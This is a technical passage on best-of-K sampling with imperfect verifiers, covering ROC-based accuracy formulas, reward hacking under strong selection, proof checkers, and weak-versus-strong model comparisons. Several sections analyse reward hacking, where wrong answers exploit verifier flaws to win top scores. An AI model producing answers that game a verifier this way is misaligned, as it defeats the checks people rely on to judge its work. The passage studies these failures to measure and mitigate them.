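Two verifiers with the same AUC give the same accuracy at K = 2, even if their ROC curves have different slopes at the origin. For example, suppose verifier A has the curve τ = f^(1/3), and verifier B's curve consists of two straight lines that meet at (f, τ) = (0.25, 0.75). Both have an AUC of 0.75, but A's curve is infinitely steep at the origin, while B's has a slope of 3.

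For larger K, we can calculate accuracy from the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Take a wrong candidate that a fraction F of wrong candidates outscore. A fraction T(F) of correct candidates also outscore it, where T is the ROC curve. Another random candidate scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

All K − 1 others must score lower for this candidate to win. Averaging over F and allowing any of the K candidates to be the winner gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues prove:

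accuracy = 1 − K(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(K−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

| K | Verifier A, p = 0.1 | Verifier B, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.244 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.250 |
| No limit on K | 1 | 0.250 |

A trial with K = 2 could not distinguish these verifiers, even though accuracy approaches 1 with one and 1/4 with the other as K grows. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that whenever best-of-K accuracy has a limit below 1, other verifiers could produce nearly the same accuracy up to any chosen K and then approach 0 or 1. If the accuracy curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline as K grows, but its limit could still be 1.

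The effect was milder on real questions. On GSM8K, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy with few draws, and a gap appeared as the number of draws grew.

A better forecast requires information about the verifier's errors, which can come from a few labelled examples. Iyengar predicted accuracy by combining the coverage forecasts, made from 32 candidates per task, with estimates of the verifier's error rates. With a simulated verifier, these predictions missed by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. This was a favourable test because the simulation satisfied the formula's assumptions. With real programming tests, the predictions missed by 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law.

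Forecasts for top-scored candidates were less accurate. On the software repair tasks, Iyengar's method was off by 3.3 points on average and the power law by 1.6. The result depended heavily on the few highest scores. Replacing their measured distribution with a normal distribution turned a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate.

### When more candidates lower accuracy

If the answer is picked at random from the accepted candidates, its chance of being correct depends on their average precision. If the top-scored candidate is picked instead, that chance depends on precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. On the software repair tasks, with two or more attempts, submitting the top-scored patch beat every acceptance threshold that Iyengar tried. But if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers, sampling more candidates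 can make the results worse.

Suppose a verifier scores almost everything perfectly, but one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer that exploits a flaw and gets the highest score of all. Again let p = 0.1. The system succeeds if it has at least one correct candidate and none of these flawed ones, so

accuracy = 0.999^K − 0.899^K.

Accuracy peaks at about 0.95 with 44 candidates, then falls to 0.37 with 1,000 and below 0.01 with 5,000. It falls because the system picks the candidate with the highest score. If the system instead chose at random among correct and flawed candidates alike, its accuracy could reach at most 0.99, so the same error would do little harm.

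An imperfect verifier can lead to *over-optimization*, also called reward hacking, in which stronger selection raises the score but lowers the quality the score is supposed to measure. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this for reward models in 2023. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same effect on GSM8K, where best-of-K accuracy under several reward models first rose and then fell as K grew.

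Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline by comparing the highest-scored correct answer with the highest-scored wrong one. If the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w, then the highest of n scores from a group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), using that group's μ and σ. A higher mean favors correct answers at small K, but at large K the group with the larger standard deviation has the top score, because σ is multiplied by a term that grows with n.

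If wrong answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two maxima are about equal when the number of candidates reaches

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.5 and a difference of 1 between the means, n* is about 7. Increasing the difference to 2 raises n* to nearly 3,000. A modest improvement in the verifier can postpone the decline beyond any K a team would use. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of candidates and does not give the exact peak.

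Accuracy can also fall before it rises as K grows, if correct answers have a lower mean score but a larger spread. These patterns agree with the result of Dorner and colleagues that best-of-K can lose accuracy only when the ROC curve is not concave. A larger spread among wrong answers' scores makes the curve flat at the origin, so accuracy approaches zero as K grows.

Yano and colleagues then applied six reward models to the stored answers from the 2024 repeated-sampling experiments, which included 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As K increased, accuracy usually rose more slowly than coverage, and sometimes levelled off or declined.

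### How much a correlated score is worth

Quality is not always a matter of right or wrong. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyze a model in which each candidate has a quality G and a score P. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. We can write

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is noise that is independent of the score. Selecting the highest P tells us nothing about Z, so the noise averages to zero and

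expected quality = ρ · (expected highest score among K) ≈ ρ√(2 ln K).

A score with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 therefore delivers half the gain of a perfect one at the same K. For large K, matching a perfect verifier's choice among K candidates takes K^(1/ρ²) candidates, which is K⁴ for ρ = 0.5. This formula overestimates the number needed when K is small. For K = 4, it gives 256 candidates, while the exact calculation gives about 31.

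In the model, a higher score always implies higher expected quality, so verifier errors slow improvement but never cause a decline. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with short programs whose quality they could measure by running them. They used a simple learned verifier that judged the programs from surface features. In a small programming language, the quality of the verifier's choices peaked near K = 512 and then fell. In a much larger language, the quality of a similar verifier's choices levelled off, while a stronger verifier's choices kept improving up to K = 4,096. A weak verifier therefore does not always cause a decline, at least at these values of K.

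Correlation was also a poor guide to the size of the gain. In the larger language, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's quality at K = 4,096. Language-model judges of real code had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of a perfect verifier's quality at K = 32. Selection depends only on how a verifier ranks the candidates, and a judge can rank them well even if its scores do not rise in proportion to quality. Replacing ordinary correlation with rank correlation reduced the median prediction error for these judges to about 4%.

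### Limiting the strength of selection

One remedy for over-optimization is to draw fewer samples. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores as they arrive, treat the group with the higher mean as correct, and stop sampling near the estimated n*. The method needs no labelled answers, but it depends on correct answers having the higher mean score. It improved accuracy on problems where over-optimization occurred, but not on those where accuracy was still rising.

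*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point where stronger selection stops helping. Selection can also be weakened without reducing K. *Soft best-of-K* does this by picking a candidate at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method in robot control with 75 candidates per choice. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of verifier error. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, where the reward model is less certain. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with K.

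Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study an explicit limit on how far selection may shift the model's answers. They call this limit coverage, but it has nothing to do with pass@K. It is a number β: at β = 1 the system must answer exactly as the unselected model would, and larger values let it favour some answers more strongly. They compare an imperfect verifier with a perfect one under the same limit and calculate the accuracy lost,

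loss = (gain available to a perfect verifier) × (1 − αJ),

where J = τ − f, known as Youden's index, measures how well the verifier separates correct from wrong answers. The factor α depends on β, p and s. As β increases, the loss passes through three regimes:

- **Transport regime.** While β is below both 1/p and 1/s, a perfect verifier could gain more from each relaxation of the limit, and the loss grows with it.
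- **Policy improvement regime.** Between 1/p and 1/s, the outcome depends on how strict the verifier is. If it accepts fewer candidates than are correct (s below p), a perfect verifier has already reached its maximum and the imperfect one can catch up. If it accepts more (s above p), the loss continues to grow.
- **Saturation regime.** Once β exceeds both values, relaxing the limit further changes nothing.

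On a task with p = 0.1, the loss for the verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 rises from 0.19 to 0.33 in the middle regime. For a stricter verifier with τ = 0.6 and f = 0.01, the loss starts at 0.27 and ends at 0.13. The stricter verifier rejects many more correct answers, but its ratio τ/f is 60 instead of 18. In the saturation regime, the loss is exactly 1 − a/s, the gap between the precision ceiling and perfect accuracy.

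## How much do real verifiers recover?

In Hu's measurements, the example tests printed with programming problems recovered 69% of the oracle gap. Tests that a model wrote for the same problems recovered 23%, and models asked to choose the best program recovered at most 30%. On a set of science questions, using models to choose the answer lowered accuracy.

### Tasks fixed and tasks spoiled

A selector can replace a wrong answer with a correct one, but it can also do the reverse. Hu writes the net gain from a fixed set of candidates as

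gain = P(recoverable, signal available) · q − P(already correct, signal available) · h.

A signal is available if the verifier produces something usable, such as a test that runs. For recoverable tasks, where the default answer is wrong but another candidate is correct, q is the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate when a signal is available. For tasks whose default answer is correct, h is the probability that the selector replaces it with a wrong one.

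Suppose the default answer is correct on 70 of 100 tasks, 12 tasks are recoverable, and the other 18 have no correct candidate. The verifier gives a signal on 10 of the 12 recoverable tasks and on 60 of the 70 correct ones. With q = 0.6, the selector fixes 6 of those 10, and with h = 0.05, it spoils 3 of those 60. Accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, whereas a perfect verifier would reach 82%.

Here the correct tasks with a signal outnumber the recoverable ones by six to one, so selection helps only if q is more than six times h. This condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, because there are more correct answers to spoil and often fewer wrong ones to fix. If only 3 tasks were recoverable, all with a signal, the same selector would fix 1.8 on average and still spoil 3 correct answers.

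### Choosing among programs

Hu applied several selectors to the 2,888 sets of five LiveCodeBench candidates described earlier. The table counts sets, which come from three runs over largely the same problems.

| Selector | Accuracy | Fixed | Spoiled | Signal active | Agreement with official verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 72.33% | – | – | – | – |
| Model from another family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 100% of available records | not measured |
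| Tests written by a model | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 35.77% | 53.05% (MCC 0.248) |
| Model from the same family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 99.68% | not measured |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 85.66% | 92.98% (MCC 0.825) |
| Perfect selection | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | – | – |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association. It is more informative here than percentage agreement because about 72% of the programs were correct. A verifier that accepted every program would therefore have agreed with the official verdict more often than the generated tests did, but it would have been useless for selection.

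The generated tests mostly erred by rejecting correct programs. If 72% of all candidates are correct, the two agreement figures imply that these tests accepted about 41% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones. When no program passed, the selector kept the first candidate, so a false rejection usually meant missing a chance to replace a wrong program, not replacing a correct program with a wrong one. Such missed chances were common. Generated tests existed for 77% of the tasks, but at least one candidate passed them on only 36%.

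The public tests' agreement figures are consistent with the tests accepting every correct program and about a quarter of the wrong ones. This would explain why the tests spoiled nothing. It would also mean that on the 104 recoverable tasks they missed, a wrong program passed too.

The result for public tests may overstate how well they would work on new software. Hu calls them a partial oracle because the visible tests may overlap with the tests that decide the official verdict. Hu checked for overlap on only 50 of the 1,055 problems.

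The same-family model fixed more than twice as many sets as the generated tests but spoiled 98, or 4.7% of those that were already correct. Its accuracy was 0.8 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.0, so the experiment doesn't show which selector is more accurate. The generated tests spoiled far fewer correct sets, which matters to a team that would rather miss an improvement than break working code.

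### Mathematics and science questions

Hu compared selectors with majority voting on 250 hard MATH problems, each run three times. A symbolic check raised accuracy by 4.67 percentage points, correcting 39 of majority voting's wrong answers and replacing 4 of its right ones with wrong ones. A model from the same family as the generator lowered accuracy by 3.20 points, correcting 17 answers and replacing 41 right ones with wrong ones. A model from another family lowered it by 1.87 points.

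The symbolic check groups final answers that are mathematically equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and picks from the strongest group. It doesn't test whether an answer solves the problem, so its success shows the value of counting votes properly more than that of verification. A separate check that tried to test answers against the problem got 419 of 750 right, compared with 420 for voting.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, there was little to recover. The first candidate was correct 47.64% of the time and coverage with five candidates was 50.67%, which left an oracle gap of 3.03 points. All five candidates gave the same answer in 88% of the sets. The same-family model fixed 5 of the 18 recoverable answers but replaced 15 of the 283 correct ones with wrong answers, so accuracy fell by 1.68 points.

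A better selector might not have helped much on GPQA-Diamond. On LiveCodeBench, the same-family model fixed 58.7% of recoverable answers and spoiled 4.7% of correct ones. At those rates, it would still have lost about half a point on GPQA-Diamond, because correct answers there outnumbered recoverable ones by almost 16 to 1.

The small gap depends on the model and its settings as well as on the questions. Hu found that only 0.67% of answers were recoverable with a weaker Qwen model, because its candidates were even more alike. More varied sampling might widen the gap.

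### A model that compares finished attempts

Model judges can do better when they give finer scores. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts by an AI agent and rate each on a 20-step scale. Using only the model's most likely score, as a standard judge does, produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, eliminated the ties.

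On Terminal-Bench V2, where agents carry out long tasks on the command line, the judge raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5. Coverage was 92.1%, so the judge recovered 38% of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, it chose among one attempt from each of three models. Accuracy rose from the models' average of 76.1% to 78.2%, with coverage of 84.4%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, 1.4 points below the accuracy with the judge.

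In tests on Terminal-Bench, this judge scored the correct attempt above the wrong one in about 78% of pairs. We can relate this figure to the oracle gap. With two candidates, the formula for best-of-2 accuracy gives a gain of p(1 − p)(2 · AUC − 1), where AUC is the share of such pairs ranked correctly. The oracle gap is p(1 − p), so the share recovered is

2 · AUC − 1.

A judge that ranks 78% of pairs correctly therefore recovers 56% of the gap at K = 2, and one that ranks 60% correctly recovers 20%.

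### When the verifier should answer the question itself

A capable model that chooses between answers may be solving the problem itself and picking the answer that matches its own. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving for questions about long videos. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced eight answers to each question. A second model watched the video and chose among the eight. It also answered the same questions without seeing those answers. The *selection increment* is the second model's accuracy when choosing minus its accuracy when answering alone.

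| Benchmark | Verifier | Majority vote | Verifier answering alone | Verifier choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-V | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| MLVU-Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% |

On TempCompass, Muse Spark, a model from Meta, scored about one point higher without the candidates than the pipeline did. The pipeline's lead of about eight points over the majority vote therefore doesn't by itself show excellent selection. Muse Spark alone is the better system there, and it avoids generating and reading eight answers.

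A verifier can have a large selection increment without being good. The candidates raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-V, a small Microsoft model, by 19 points, but it was still seven points less accurate than the vote. The model also tended to choose options near the top of the list. On another benchmark, EgoSchema, the last option was correct 23.4% of the time, but Phi-3.5-V chose it only 13.4% of the time.

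Selection helped most clearly on Video-Holmes with GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier, because choosing among the candidates beat both the vote and the verifier's own answers. The verifier still recovered only 28% of the gap between the Qwen model's single-answer accuracy of 55.6% and its coverage of 78.8%. Some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses, since the model made eight attempts at each six-option question.

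Part of the measured gain also depends on the scoring rule. A verifier could name an option that none of the candidates had chosen, and the usual scoring counts this as a successful selection if the option is correct. When the study counted only options that a candidate had chosen, its largest gain over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

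A wide gap between coverage and the majority vote did not guarantee a gain either. On TempCompass, the gap was about 11 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.4 points. On MLVU-Test, the gap was about 14 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points below the vote, a difference that was not statistically significant. On VRBench, where the vote was already 91% accurate, both strong verifiers did worse than the vote.

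### Proof checkers

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. Comparator, a formal proof checker, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement from Lean's standard axioms. It replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every logical step, so a submission cannot pass by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

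With one attempt per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

False acceptance of a proof is negligible here, so accuracy on the formal statements equals coverage. Problems 548 and 571 would probably have stayed open if the researchers had stopped after one attempt. But 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no valid proof, so even a perfect verifier had nothing to select. These results don't give a clean coverage curve because the extra attempts differed in budget and agent setup.

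The checker's own errors are few enough to count. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through two independent checkers. The first accepted solutions to 147 conjectures and the second to 144. The second rejected submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

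A proof checker cannot detect when a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a program could prove, including false statements and statements with contradictory assumptions. Some versions share problems, so this is not a count of distinct errors. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero as 0, so a statement can look right but mean something else.

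Such defects can push scores in either direction. Two models solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other faulty statements are easier than the original problem. The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the error until then.

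Mistakes that make a statement easy to prove matter most when the real problems are hard. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it solved nine. If seven other statements (2%) had contained such mistakes and the agent had proved them, seven of its 16 accepted proofs (44%) would have been for the wrong problem. More attempts would not remove these errors, because every attempt uses the same faulty statement.

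Human review can catch them, and the work is manageable because only solved statements need review. Experts on Tsoukalas and colleagues' team checked each statement after the agent had solved it. For two problems, the agent's first proofs relied on an unintended reading of "density" that the original wording allowed. The team changed the statements to match the intended meaning, and the agent solved those too. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the AI-written statements in advance, which made up 18 of their 68 conjectures. Most of the others came from an existing public library.

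The same problem arises when Lean checks parts of an informal argument. *FaithSieve* (2026) translates individual steps of a written proof into Lean and counts a successful formal proof as strong evidence only if the translation is faithful. A translation that drops an assumption or reverses an implication can still be provable.

### Why some verifiers recover more

The next table shows the share of the oracle gap each selector recovered, starting from single-attempt accuracy. The rows differ in task, model and number of candidates, so small differences between them mean little.

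| Selector | Benchmark | K | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | LiveCodeBench | 5 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-grained scores | Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 38% |
| Same-family model | LiveCodeBench | 5 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Video-Holmes | 8 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-grained scores | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 25% |
| Tests written by a model | LiveCodeBench | 5 | 23% |
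| Same-family model | GPQA-Diamond | 5 | −56% |

Public tests and generated tests both run the program, so running code cannot explain the difference between them. The people who set the problem wrote the public tests and knew the correct outputs. A model that writes its own tests has to work out those outputs itself. If it misunderstands the problem, it may write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. Proof checkers have the same advantage as public tests when a mathematician has written or reviewed the statement to be proved.

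Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that the source of the standard determines what a verdict can guarantee. In one example, a checker passed all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the language model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems.

The best verifiers also gave signals often and did little harm. Public tests gave a signal on 86% of tasks and spoiled no correct answers. Generated tests spoiled almost none but usually gave no signal, while the model selectors almost always gave an answer and often spoiled a correct one.

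A model used as a verifier helps more if it makes different mistakes from the solver. Lu, Teehan and colleagues, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), found that models gained little from checking their own solutions, and that the benefit shrank as the verifier's own solutions became more similar to the solver's. Verifiers from another model family often did better. On LiveCodeBench, Hu's selector from another family did worse than the same-family one, but it was also smaller, so a different family may not make up for a lack of ability.

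## Can a weaker model with many samples match a stronger one?

With a perfect verifier, a weak model can outperform a much stronger one. In the 2024 repeated-sampling experiments, Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH after 10,000 attempts was about twice the single-attempt accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model about 50 times larger. An imperfect verifier can make such a result impossible, because its false acceptances limit accuracy at any K.

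### When no number of samples is enough

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give a condition under which a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a strong one, whatever its budget:

P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that the verifier accepts).

The left side is the strong model's accuracy with one attempt and no verifier. The right side is the weak model's precision after verification, which is the highest accuracy it can reach by drawing more samples.

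With the verifier from the earlier examples (τ = 0.9, f = 0.05), a weak model with a solve rate of 0.1 on every task has a ceiling of 0.667. It therefore cannot match a strong model that solves 70% of tasks at the first attempt. It needs 16 candidates to match one that solves 60%, and 32 to match one that solves 66%.

This comparison favours the weak model, since the strong one gets one attempt and no verifier. If the strong model used the same verifier, with the same error rates, its ceiling at a solve rate of 0.7 would be 0.977.

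### The HumanEval and MBPP experiments

Stroebl and colleagues tested the condition on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, which served as the verifier. A program counted as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the benchmarks. The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models available in 2024, ranging from older systems such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the strongest.

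Programs from weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the extended ones. Across model families, precision after verification rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. For several models, this precision was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of samples.

In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B picked out the right numbers but converted them all to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other wrongly accepted programs mishandled an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one. Wrongly accepted programs also followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct programs did.

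Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks than on the benchmarks as a whole.

Some of the programs counted as wrong are debatable, because the task descriptions do not always specify how to handle unusual inputs. Stroebl and colleagues expect this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this. They removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, because faulty extended tests were the more likely explanation.

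Another choice probably makes the weakest models look better than they are. The main estimates leave out tasks on which a model never passed the original tests, and these are likely to be the hardest for it. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

### Which precision to compare

When tasks differ in difficulty, the precision in the condition has to be an average over tasks, not over accepted answers. The two can be far apart. Stroebl and colleagues summarize Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval with two groups of tasks. It has a solve rate of 0.87 on the easier 58% and 0.13 on the other 42%, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The success formula then gives these values:

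| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt, no verifier | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Ceiling with unlimited attempts | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

With more samples, the weaker model's accuracy levels off at 72%, below the 80% of tasks that a strong model solves. When the weaker model makes one attempt at each task, 84% of the programs that pass the verifier are correct, but that share falls with more attempts, as it does on any benchmark of mixed difficulty with an imperfect verifier.

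### Two rates with the same name

Stroebl and colleagues (2024) report that weaker models have a higher false positive rate. Iyengar reused the programs they released and reports that stronger models have the higher rate, describing this as a replication. Both are right, because the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities.

Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong (1 minus precision), while Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (f). On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking 17 models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). MBPP and the public tests of CodeContests showed the same pattern.

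A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a weak model has a solve rate of 0.05 and a strong model 0.85. The verifier accepts every correct answer, 2% of the weak model's wrong answers, and 30% of the strong model's wrong answers.

| Out of 1,000 candidates | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (all accepted) | 50 | 850 |
| Wrong | 950 | 150 |
| Wrong but accepted | 19 | 45 |
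| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 28% | 5% |

The weak model cannot match the strong one here at any K. The strong model's wrong answers are 15 times as likely to pass the verifier, but it produces far fewer of them and many more correct answers. Even if the verifier accepted all of the strong model's wrong answers, 85% of that model's accepted answers would be correct, compared with 72% for the weak model.

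The distinction matters when a team replaces its model but keeps its tests. If the team measured f = 0.02 with the weak model and assumed the same value for the strong one, it would expect about 0.4% of the strong model's accepted answers to be wrong, when the true figure would be 5%.

There are at least two possible reasons why f rises with a model's strength. A strong model's wrong programs may fail only on rare inputs that the tests omit, whereas a weak model's may fail on almost any input. A strong model's errors may also come mostly from tasks with poor tests, if it solves nearly every task with thorough ones. Iyengar's figures do not show how much each reason contributes.

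### Reward models and fixed thresholds

When a verifier gives a score, whether a stronger model's wrong answers pass more often can depend on the threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With the same threshold for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

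The reward models had apparently scored the larger model's answers higher in general, whether right or wrong. If all of a generator's scores rise by the same amount, raising its threshold by that amount restores the old values of τ and f. This adjustment isn't possible with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests, which has no threshold.

Setting the threshold requires some labelled answers from each generator. The adjustment is unnecessary when the system submits the highest-scoring answer from one model, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. It would matter if the candidates came from both models, since the larger model's wrong answers could outrank the smaller model's correct ones.

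### Models that judge other models' answers

A threshold cannot fix a verifier that is worse at recognizing a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in language models that reason about an answer and then accept or reject it. The study used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems.

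When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to math problems, its false acceptance rate was 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so a different mix of problems cannot explain the difference. In the cases they read, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

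Verifiers accepted most correct answers from every generator, and only slightly more from the strong ones. The difficulty of the problem, measured by the average solve rate of all 15 models, mattered more. On harder problems, verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. One likely reason for rejecting more correct answers is that a verifier often works out its own answer for comparison. On a hard problem, its own answer is more often wrong, so it rejects a correct one that disagrees.

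These two patterns have opposite effects on a weak model. Its mistakes are easier to catch, which raises the maximum precision it can reach. In the Qwen2.5-72B example, acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/0.32, or about 3.1, for Llama-3.1-8B, and by at most 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. With the 3.1 limit, a weak model with a solve rate of 0.5 could reach a precision of up to 0.76. On hard problems, however, a weak model seldom finds a correct answer, and the verifier is more likely to reject the few it finds.

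Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a shared verifier narrows the gap between two generators. They sampled 64 answers per problem and calculated the share of answers accepted by the verifier, GPT-4o, that were correct. If it rejected all 64, they used the plain solve rate instead. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with an average solve rate between 0.7 and 0.8, verification reduced Gemma2-9B's gap to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. This is a harder test than the condition above, because both models had the verifier's help. Over whole datasets, the gap shrank by more than 30% for most pairs of weak and strong models.

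Strong generators gained little more from a better verifier than from a weaker one. When Qwen2.5-72B generated the answers, verification by either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B added at most about 10 points at any difficulty level. Two verifiers that reasoned longer before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors as the generators became stronger.

### A small model that caught up on software repair

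The most favourable result for a weak model comes from Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. With eight attempts and a selector without access to the benchmark's hidden tests, it solved 76.4%. Perfect selection among the eight would have solved 79.0%.

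The selector reads the issue and the patches without running any code. In the first of its two stages, a critic judges each patch separately, voting five times on whether it fixes the issue without breaking anything else. The system drops any patch that gets no yes votes.

A tournament then compares every pair of remaining patches. Before choosing, the judging model must write down a likely cause of the failure, list what each patch changes, and check whether those changes would fix the failure or affect unrelated behaviour. It sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the model prefers it both times, so a bias towards the first patch produces a tie. Each win is worth one point, and the system submits the patch with the most points.

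Most of the gain came from the tournament. Without the critic, accuracy was 75.8%, only three fewer issues solved. Requiring more yes votes from the critic gave between 76.0% and 76.4%. The share of the gap that the selector recovered depends slightly on the baseline. It was 78% measured from the 67.0% accuracy of a separate run, and 75% measured from the 68.4% average accuracy of the eight patches in the pool.

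The 76.4% equals the reported score of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model of late 2025. A version of the nano system with three comparisons per pair and no critic reached 76.2% at a similar cost, $1.10 per issue against a reported $1.05 for Claude. Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that the two systems ran under different settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### Why this does not contradict the condition

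The condition rules out a match only when the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is above the weak model's ceiling. GPT-5.4 nano started within 10 points of Claude Opus 4.5, and its selector was good enough to close the gap. Even with a perfect selector, it could not have matched a model that solved 85% of the issues in one attempt, because its eight patches included a correct one for only 79.0% of issues. Sixteen attempts raised this to just 79.2%.

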